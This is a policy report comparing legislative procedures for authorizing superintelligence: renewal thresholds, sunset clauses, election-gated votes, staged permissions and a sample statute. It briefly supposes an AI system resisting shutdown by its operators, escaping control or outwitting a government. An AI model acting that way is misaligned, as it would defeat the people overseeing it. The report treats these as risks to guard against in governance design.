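Suppose a permission lasts two years and has a 90% chance of renewal each time. If the votes are independent, the chance that it survives five renewals is 0.9^5, or about 59%. It therefore has about a 41% chance of ending within ten years, even though it is likely to be renewed at each vote.

A higher threshold changes this a great deal. Suppose support for renewal in a 100-member legislature averages 58 votes and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of a little under six. Supporters then reach at least 51 votes nine times in ten.

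| Votes needed to renew | Chance at each renewal | Chance of surviving all five |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 90% | 59% |
| 55 | 73% | 20% |
| 60 | 40% | 1% |
| 67 | 7% | About 1 in 500,000 |

These figures treat the votes as independent. If each renewal vote after the first has an even chance of repeating the previous result, the chance of surviving five renewal votes rises from 59% to 73% with a 51-vote threshold, and from 1% to 10% with a 60-vote threshold. Even then, raising the threshold from 51 votes to 60 makes a permission that would probably last a decade very unlikely to do so.

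Whether that is an improvement depends on which permissions end. If a safe project has a 98% chance of renewal at each vote and a dangerous one has a 60% chance, the safe project has about a 90% chance of surviving five votes and the dangerous one about 8%. If both have a 90% chance at each vote, because members have learned nothing that distinguishes the two projects, the sunset is equally likely to stop either one.

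No renewal threshold affects what happens before the first renewal vote. Suppose a dangerous project has a 10% chance of causing an irreversible disaster in each two-year period. Over twelve years without a sunset, the chance of disaster is 47%. A sunset every two years reduces it to 38% if each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, and to 16% if each has a 40% chance. Ten of those 16 percentage points come from the first two years. A legislature that applies a weaker standard to its first vote because a sunset will provide a second chance still takes that full 10% risk.

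For most permissions, I would require the same majority at renewal as at the start. A lower requirement would let a coalition continue a project it could not have started, while a higher one would make long projects nearly impossible to finish. If renewal fails by accident, supporters can seek permission again when they have the votes.

### What a lapse can stop

A lapse is most useful during training, because the developer has to stop the computation when the licence expires. The law can also forbid data-centre operators to serve the run after that date, so that a developer who wanted to continue would need other companies to break the law too. The statute should specify what happens to the unfinished weights. If the developer may keep them, it will hold a nearly complete system while it lobbies for renewal, and somebody may steal it. Sealed storage under an inspector's control would reduce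 the risk of theft, and deletion would remove it for any copy the inspector knew about.

Once a model has been trained, the lapse of its authorization has no more force than any other order to stop. It can shut down running copies and cut off customers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Permission to publish the weights for one week would have the same lasting effect as permanent permission, so adding a sunset clause would only mislead the members voting for it.

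A permission should not expire only on a fixed date, because training takes just weeks or months. Under a single two-year permission, a developer could train a system, use it internally and publish it before the first renewal vote. Training, internal use and publication therefore each need a separate permission, which should end when that act is complete or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. A trained system would then stay switched off unless the legislature voted to allow its internal use.

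A fixed expiry date also gives a developer who expects to lose the renewal a reason to finish before the deadline, perhaps by cutting short the safety tests. The law can weaken this incentive by forbidding the developer to enlarge or speed up the training run in the final months, and by requiring separate permission for every later step, so that the developer gains less by finishing early.

### Money already spent and systems already in use

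By the time of a renewal vote, the developer may have spent billions, and the usual advice to ignore money already spent then favours renewal. Suppose a training run costs $10 billion, and legislators value its expected benefit, after allowing for the danger, at $8 billion. They should refuse it. If they permit it by mistake and the developer has spent $9 billion when the licence expires, finishing costs only $1 billion more for the same $8 billion benefit. Legislators who would never have approved the project now have a reason to continue it, even though no one has shown that it is any safer.

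Developers can see this too, which gives them a reason to spend early. A drafter can't remove this effect but can avoid strengthening it. The authorizing law should state that nobody is entitled to renewal, or to compensation if renewal fails. Investors will ask for the opposite. In November 2026 the US Senate passed a permitting bill by 63 to 32 that limits the government's ability to revoke permits granted by earlier administrations, and the House sent it to the president on 1 December, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). That protection makes sense for a power line, which nobody will finance if each new president can cancel it. A similar protection for a superintelligence permit would defeat the purpose of a sunset.

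Dependence on a system is a stronger argument for renewing it than sunk investment, because stopping the system would do real harm. Michigan Public (2026) reported that, according to the American government, section 702 is a source for over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. Supporters of renewing a superintelligence's authorization would use similar figures if it ran hospitals or electricity grids. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge made the general point that people can control a technology while it is new but don't yet know what harm it will do, and that by the time they know, it is too embedded to change easily.

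A legislature can slow this down by keeping public access small until the first renewal. It could cap the number of customers, exclude hospitals and power companies, and require every customer to keep a working alternative. The sandbox model is useful because it restricts who may take part as well as for how long. At expiry, the law could bar new customers immediately and give existing ones a few weeks to switch to their alternatives. This wind-down should be allowed only if inspectors still consider the system safe to run, because otherwise dependence becomes an excuse for leaving a dangerous system on.

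### Time limits in AI proposals

Some published AI proposals already contain time limits, and they vary in whom they favour. In May 2025 the US House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The sunset applied to a ban on regulation, so the states would have regained their powers only in 2035. ChatGPT was then less than three years old, and nobody could predict the effects of ten years without state regulation. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 to 1.

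Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, proposed in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal regulations, which officials could renew. The European Union's AI Act lets companies test certain high-risk systems in real conditions for six months, and for another six if they notify the authority and explain why they need the time. Neither extension requires a new vote in the legislature. That may be reasonable for a hiring tool or a medical device that an official can withdraw. An extension for superintelligence would be a second authorization and should go back to the legislature.

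ControlAI's 2024 plan *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years. A statute based on it would have to specify what happens after that. If the ban simply expired, a developer could prepare in advance and begin training a superintelligence as soon as the ban ended, even if no one had learned how to control such a system.

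## Comparing complete rules for a superintelligence authorization

A ban on superintelligence needs to state how it can end, whether it lasts 20 years or has no end date. No government, campaign or research group appears to have published a rule that would require a supermajority, a second vote or an intervening election before a national legislature could permit superintelligence. The complete rules compared here are therefore this report's own, assembled from procedures that countries use for other decisions.

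### The nearest published proposals

The most detailed plans are for treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips. The *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, describes how the coalition would make decisions. An executive council would act by unanimous consensus, and a technical body would update the limits on training. The technical body's director-general could change key limits in an emergency, but the change would need the council's approval after 30 days. If the change tightened a limit, a single government could apparently end it by withholding consent.

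Unanimity is less strict than it sounds here because the rule counts governments. Two governments that wanted to go ahead would satisfy it easily, whatever their legislatures thought. Under *Article III* of another draft treaty, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, each member country has one vote in a conference that meets at least once a year, so Palau's vote would count as much as China's.

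Other proposals would involve the public. *We Did Not Consent*, a petition on Change.org, calls for a global council that could authorize or halt the largest AI projects, and for "referendum-style processes". That phrase could mean anything from a binding vote with a 75% threshold to a nonbinding consultation. Lawfare (2024) published a proposal for a national advisory referendum in the United States, but its aim was to push Congress to regulate AI.

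A constitutional amendment proposed in Congress in January 1916 would have required a national vote before Congress declared an aggressive war (Amendments Project, 1916). It made exceptions for insurrection, invasion and "threatened invasion". A government that wanted a war could nearly always have found a threat, and an exception for cases where a rival is about to build superintelligence would be just as easy to use.

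### Four complete rules

Suppose superintelligence is banned and a developer wants permission to build it. Under a single-vote rule, one simple majority is enough. A two-thirds rule requires a single vote in each chamber, with approval by two thirds of all members. An election rule requires approval by a majority of all members, then a general election, then approval by two thirds of all members. A staged rule requires approval by a majority of all members before training, again before internal use and again before public access, and each permission expires within two years.

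| | False approval | False refusal | Public consent | Speed | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single vote | Likely in a panic or a close vote | Least likely | Only through the previous election | Days or weeks | Little to evade, but the permission can hide in a larger bill |
| Two thirds in each chamber | Unlikely in a close vote, likely in a panic | Likely | Usually needs opposition parties | Days or weeks, if the votes exist | Easy if an ordinary law can override it |
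| Two votes and an election | Least likely | Most likely | Voters can respond, among other issues | Two to four years from January 2027 | Timing of the first vote; exemptions |
| Staged permissions | Likely at the first step, less so later if tests are informative | Moderate, and repeated at each step | Weak, unless an election falls between steps | Weeks to begin, a year or more to finish | Calling one step by another's name; routine renewal |

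The two hypothetical votes in the Riksdag show how these rules differ. A panicked vote of 300 to 49 passes at once under the single-vote and two-thirds rules. Under the staged rule, training could start immediately, but members would have to vote again before anyone used the system. Only the election rule would delay the start of training. The close vote of 168 to 165 passes under the single-vote rule but fails under the other three, which all require at least 175 votes in favor.

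A two-thirds rule would often reject sound projects. On the assumptions used for renewals, a sound project with average support of 58 votes out of 100 would rarely reach 67. If good test results raised average support to 70, it would reach 67 nearly three times in four. A two-thirds rule is therefore tolerable only if evidence can change members' minds, and the election rule at least allows time for that.

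In the United States, two thirds of each chamber can override a presidential veto, so any permission that satisfied the two-thirds rule could become law against the president's wishes. Under a single-vote rule, the president could still block a permission that had less than two-thirds support in either chamber.

A legislature may not be able to adopt a two-thirds rule on its own. The Maine Attorney General (2007) advised that the state's legislature probably could not use its own joint rules to require a two-thirds vote for spending above a statutory limit. Majority voting was the constitutional default, and changing it would take a constitutional amendment. A state that wanted a two-thirds rule for superintelligence could face the same objection.

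None of the four rules measures public consent well. About 45 American communities voted on data-centre measures in November 2026, and about 33 restrictive ones passed, according to Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so officials could only guess from the results what they thought about superintelligence. The same is true of most general elections. A country that wants direct consent would have to add a referendum that passes only if a minimum share of the electorate votes yes.

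People in other countries get no vote under any of these rules. Senator Bernie Sanders's office quotes him as saying that the American people "and people throughout the world must determine that future", but a national legislature represents only its own voters, so giving anyone else a say would require a treaty.

### A first vote in January 2027

The election rule is the slowest, and how long it takes depends on the country. The table assumes that each legislature holds its first vote in January 2027 and that there is no early election.

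| Country | Next regular election | Earliest second vote | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 November 2028 | January 2029 | 24 months |
| Denmark | By March 2030 | April 2030 | 39 months |
| Netherlands | Spring 2030 | Late spring 2030 | About 40 months |
| Sweden | 8 September 2030 | Late September 2030 | 44 months |

The wait is shortest in the United States because the whole House of Representatives is elected every two years, though only a third of the Senate is. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2029, but the outgoing president stays in office until 20 January. A measure passed in a second vote between those dates would go to the outgoing president for signature, so the rule should bar the second vote until the new president takes office.

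Denmark could be much faster because the prime minister can call an election at a few weeks' notice. If it were held in February 2027, the second vote could follow in March. The government can therefore choose a wait of two months or one of more than three years under the same wording.

Dutch election dates are also unreliable, since governments often fall early and the country held three general elections between March 2021 and October 2025. One advantage of waiting until 2030 is that both chambers would have changed by the second reading, because the Senate is due for election in May 2027. The Dutch rule doesn't guarantee that both will change.

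January 2027 is close to the worst time to start in all four countries, because each had an election within the previous 15 months. An American developer could wait until early 2028. If the law required the first vote at least six months before ballots became available, and the first ballots went out in early September 2028, the first vote could be held as late as early March. The second vote could follow about ten months later.

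For the United States, this comparison also assumes a ban that doesn't exist. Sanders introduced S. 5493 on 23 September 2026 and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Both bills were still in committee in November and will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but that doesn't guarantee 60 votes in the Senate or the president's support. "We will only encourage superintelligence," Trump told the United Nations in September, as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. He was using the word as his new name for AI in general, so he may not have meant superintelligence in the usual sense. If he did, a ban would need two thirds of both chambers to override his veto, and for now that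 supermajority requirement protects developers from a ban.

### How much AI could change between the votes

A common measure of AI progress is the task horizon, the length of task that a system can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) found a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires 80% success. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put the doubling time at roughly four months. If that pace continued for the 24 months between votes, horizons would double six times, a factor of 64. If systems could do 16-hour tasks at the first vote, they could do tasks that take a person about six months of full-time work by the second.

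The factor depends heavily on which trend one extends. METR, the research nonprofit that developed the measure, gave two doubling times in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), one for the trend since 2019 and a shorter one for the trend since 2024.

| Doubling time | Growth over 24 months | Growth over 44 months |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | 13 times | 114 times |
| 4 months | 64 times | 2,048 times |
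| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | About 300 times | About 34,000 times |

A figure like 34,000 is too uncertain to plan around. Exponential growth ends at some point, and shortages of chips, electricity or money could slow it well before 2030. Growth could also speed up if AI systems take over more of the research. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Those tasks are mostly in software, so a long horizon doesn't by itself show that a system could escape control or outwit a government.

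Even the slowest rate in the table is a problem, because members who vote in January 2027 would be approving work that a developer does with the methods of 2029 or 2030, when systems may be able to do tasks at least ten times as long.

Some people think there is even less time. Geoffrey Hinton said in late 2026 that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, and Representative Yassamin Ansari replied to similar warnings that it "can't wait until 2027", as Common Dreams reports. They want restrictions imposed quickly, which a legislature can do by its ordinary procedure. Their urgency is a strong argument against spending two years designing the perfect rule for lifting restrictions while no ban is in force, but not against making that procedure slow.

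### Fixed wording and changing facts

A two-vote rule normally freezes the text, so the text's technical details can go out of date between the votes. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a training run in January 2029 would match one that used eight times as much computing power in January 2027. In Sweden, after 44 months, it would match one that used about 45 times as much.

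Existing bills deal with such changes in different ways. The Sanders and Casar bill tells the secretary of the new department to adjust its threshold of 10^25 operations every year, The Standard reports. This allows quick changes, but a president who wanted more development could appoint a secretary to raise the threshold. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, starts from 10^26 operations and allows a different definition only if Congress approves a rule from the secretary of energy, according to a summary by Congress Docket. This protects against the secretary loosening the definition alone, but Congress may take years to approve an urgent tightening.

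The two votes should instead decide whether to authorize superintelligence in principle, and an independent body should certify before each step that the technical conditions are met. The text that both legislatures approve would name the developer, the act, the maximum computing power and the results that the developer must demonstrate. For example, the developer might have to show that operators can shut the system down even when it is trying to prevent them. The text would leave the choice of test to the certifying body, which would use the best one available at the time. That body could also lower the limit on computing power, but never raise it.

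The ceiling has to be a fixed number, so that one pair of votes can't authorize a whole series of systems. The certifiers can lower it to account for better methods. If they find that a run of the permitted size has become eight times as effective, they can cut the ceiling to an eighth of its previous level.

This arrangement shifts a great deal of power to the certifiers. Legislators could approve the principle and leave a handful of experts to take the blame, and a developer who couldn't persuade 60 members out of 100 might find it easier to persuade three experts out of five. In their summary, Sanders and Casar would give the new department an advisory board of experts, but they describe its role as providing advice, which an official can ignore. Certifiers need the power to refuse and protection against dismissal, but they should not be able to permit anything the legislature hasn't approved.

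### Is the delay worth it?

ITIF (2026), a Washington technology think tank, calls a ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower families' costs. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* adds that advanced AI could protect people from other catastrophes, for instance by designing a universal vaccine, so a ban might block tools that humanity needs to survive. But many of these benefits may come from weaker or more specialised systems that a narrow ban would still allow. The strength of this reply depends on how the ban defines the systems it covers, and it isn't very strong under the broadest wording of the Sanders and Casar bill.

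In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that delay in developing advanced technology prevents an enormous number of possible future lives, but that safety matters far more. By his estimate, cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years. That conclusion depends on counting people who don't exist yet.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) asks what would be best for people already alive. In Bostrom's simplest comparison, they would live about 40 more years on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 more if superintelligence cured ageing and gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Building it would then raise their life expectancy even with a 97% chance that it would kill everyone.

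But that comparison is between building superintelligence now and never building it, while an authorization rule mostly decides between now and later. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so a two-year wait would deny the benefit to about 1.5% of the people now alive. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% today. On the same assumptions, waiting two years is worthwhile if it reduces the chance to below 18.8%. For Sweden's 44 months, the threshold is 17.7%. Anyone who thinks two years of serious safety research would cut the risk by more than about one percentage point should therefore accept the wait, even on a view that ignores future generations. If nobody did the research, people would die during the wait without any reduction in the risk.

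In Bostrom's fuller models, the best course is often to move quickly to a capable system and then pause briefly before full deployment, because researchers learn more by studying the actual system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. This is a serious objection to putting the hardest vote before training. But a finished system can be stolen or escape while researchers study it, and its owner will be pressing to use it. Bostrom's order will appeal more to people who trust the laboratories' security than to those who doubt it because of the events of July 2026.

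Economists have found a bias against change in some votes. Moldovanu and Rosar describe a model by Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) in which people can learn whether a reform is good only by trying it. A simple majority may then refuse a reform that most people would have liked, even though they could have repealed it if it had gone badly. When the reform is irreversible, Moldovanu and Rosar find a bias toward change instead. So the argument for trying something to see what happens has some force for a small, well-guarded training run, but very little for publishing the weights.

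The most common objection to any delay is that another country might build superintelligence while the Riksdag waits for an election, leaving Sweden exposed to the danger without having decided anything. Miotti replies that superintelligence anywhere threatens every country, including the one that builds it, so a national ban must come with agreements to prevent it elsewhere. The disagreement depends on whether the first country to build superintelligence could control it. Coming second might be disastrous if it could, but otherwise coming first would be no better. A rival that believes it can control the system will go ahead whether or not it is right, so inspecting chips and data centres would reduce the danger more than a quicker vote in Sweden.

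In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower AI development. He wrote that AI had begun to help improve itself across the industry, and he proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between developers and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Because Anthropic profits from speed, his call is better evidence than a campaigner's would be, though a slower race might also benefit a leading company.

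Miotti objects that pacing only delays an uncontrollable system by a few years, which achieves nothing. He is right if the extra time produces nothing. But it could produce methods of control, or a clear finding that there are none, and legislators could use either. Amodei's proposal leaves the pace largely to companies and governments, without the votes that would make someone answerable for going ahead.

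When CBS asked him in November who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, he answered "no one" and said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making these decisions. Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026), which recounts the interview, argues that voters shouldn't decide either, because fear would lead them to stop every advance and the market already lets people choose which technologies they want. Market choice works for telephones, which mainly affect the people who buy them. But someone who never uses a superintelligence would still share the consequences if its owner lost control of it.

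### A sample rule, clause by clause

Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the policy writer Dean Ball said any workable version of the *Statement on Superintelligence* "would not feel nice to sign". The draft below probably fits that description. It combines the election rule with the staged rule, for a legislature with two chambers, and lowers the final threshold from two thirds to three fifths because certification provides some of the protection.

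> 1. Nobody may train, use, offer or release superintelligence without permission under this law. If a system's status is in doubt, it counts as superintelligence until the Safety Authority finds otherwise.

This clause makes refusal the default, even if the legislature never votes. It also assigns the burden of proof. Sobel's British bill, as quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), defines superintelligence partly by its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities, and an inspector can hardly observe that capability safely. The clause is failing if developers keep announcing systems that fall just short of what the Authority last classified as superintelligence.

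> 2. A permission must be a bill that does nothing else. It must name one developer, one site, the maximum computing power allowed and the results the developer must demonstrate.

Members should be able to vote against superintelligence without also voting against soldiers' pay. *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that in November 2025 House leaders considered putting a ban on state AI laws into the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. A sentence about AI licences in a budget or a trade agreement, probably beginning with "notwithstanding", would be a warning sign.

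> 3. Each chamber must approve the bill by a majority of all its members, in a recorded vote, at least six months before the first ballot becomes available in a general election.

Absent members then count as opponents, and voters can find out who supported the permission before voting in the election begins, which Virginia's early voters could not do in 2025. Six months is a guess at how long a campaign needs to explain an unfamiliar issue. If every first vote takes place in the final week before the deadline, either the period is too short or developers have learned to exploit it.

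> 4. After the election, and at least twelve months after the first vote, each chamber must approve the bill again by three fifths of all its members. It may tighten the permission but may not widen it. If either chamber has not approved it within a year of first meeting, the bill lapses.

The twelve-month gap prevents a snap election from making the two votes effectively one. A three-fifths threshold usually requires support from outside the government, but is less likely than two thirds to give a single opposition leader a veto. Letting the first vote lapse stops supporters from keeping an old one in reserve. A second vote in which every party repeats its earlier position and no committee has taken new evidence is a bad sign, as are large unrelated concessions just before the vote.

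> 5. No step may begin until the Authority certifies, on evidence less than 90 days old, that the developer has demonstrated the required results. The Authority chooses the tests. It may lower the limit on computing power but may not raise it.

If task horizons double every four months, they grow by about two thirds in 90 days, so even this limit is generous. The Authority will need its own staff and computers to do more than check the developer's calculations. If it has never refused a certificate, someone should investigate whether all the applicants were excellent. It is also a bad sign if its members regularly leave to work for the companies they inspected.

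> 6. The first permission covers training only. Internal use and public access each require a new certificate and another three-fifths vote in each chamber. Releasing the weights requires a new bill under clauses 3 and 4.

A single vote after training can add something that an early promise could not, because members then have test results to consider. Publishing the weights requires repeating the full procedure, because no authority can undo publication. In the United States, these later votes would have to be on bills that go to the president, since the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't act on such matters by a resolution of one chamber. The clause is failing if a developer describes a year of ordinary work with the system as "testing".

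> 7. Every permission ends when the act is complete or two years after the vote that granted it, whichever comes first. Certificates end with the permission. The Authority may suspend any step immediately, and an ordinary law may end a permission at any time. Nobody is entitled to renewal or compensation.

Certificates must end when the permission does, because surveillance orders in the United States stayed in force after the law behind them expired. The Authority holds the power to suspend because suspension cannot wait for a debate. The expiry date matters even more in the United States, where an ordinary repeal would need the president's signature. Renewal without a debate is the familiar sign that the rules are decaying, but a more dangerous sign is a suspension order that arrives after the developer has finished.

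> 8. After a failed vote, nobody may introduce a bill for substantially the same act until after the next general election, unless the Authority certifies that the evidence has materially changed.

Repeated attempts favour the side that needs to win only once. The wait after a refusal reduces the number of attempts without making the refusal permanent. Several nearly identical applications under different company names would show that the "substantially the same" test is too weak, or that the Authority isn't enforcing it.

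> 9. Any law that weakens this rule, makes an exception to it or withdraws from a treaty supporting it must satisfy clauses 3 and 4, and takes effect only after one more general election. Parliament may add restrictions by simple majority at any time.

Without this clause, a government could exempt the one case that matters, as Palau did in 1992. The clause works reliably only in a constitution, though ignoring it might embarrass a government even if it were in an ordinary statute.

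A drafter who finds permanent entrenchment too much could limit its duration. A constitutional amendment proposed in Congress in 1977, collected by the Amendments Project, would have let American voters pass laws by national ballot. For two years after such a law took effect, Congress could have changed it only by a recorded vote of two thirds of all the members of each chamber. After that, a simple majority would have been enough. A similar clause could protect a new ban from the first reaction against it, but a developer would only have to wait for it to expire. The sign that clause 9 is failing is a bill to permit one project "in exceptional circumstances", with a promise that it will set no precedent.
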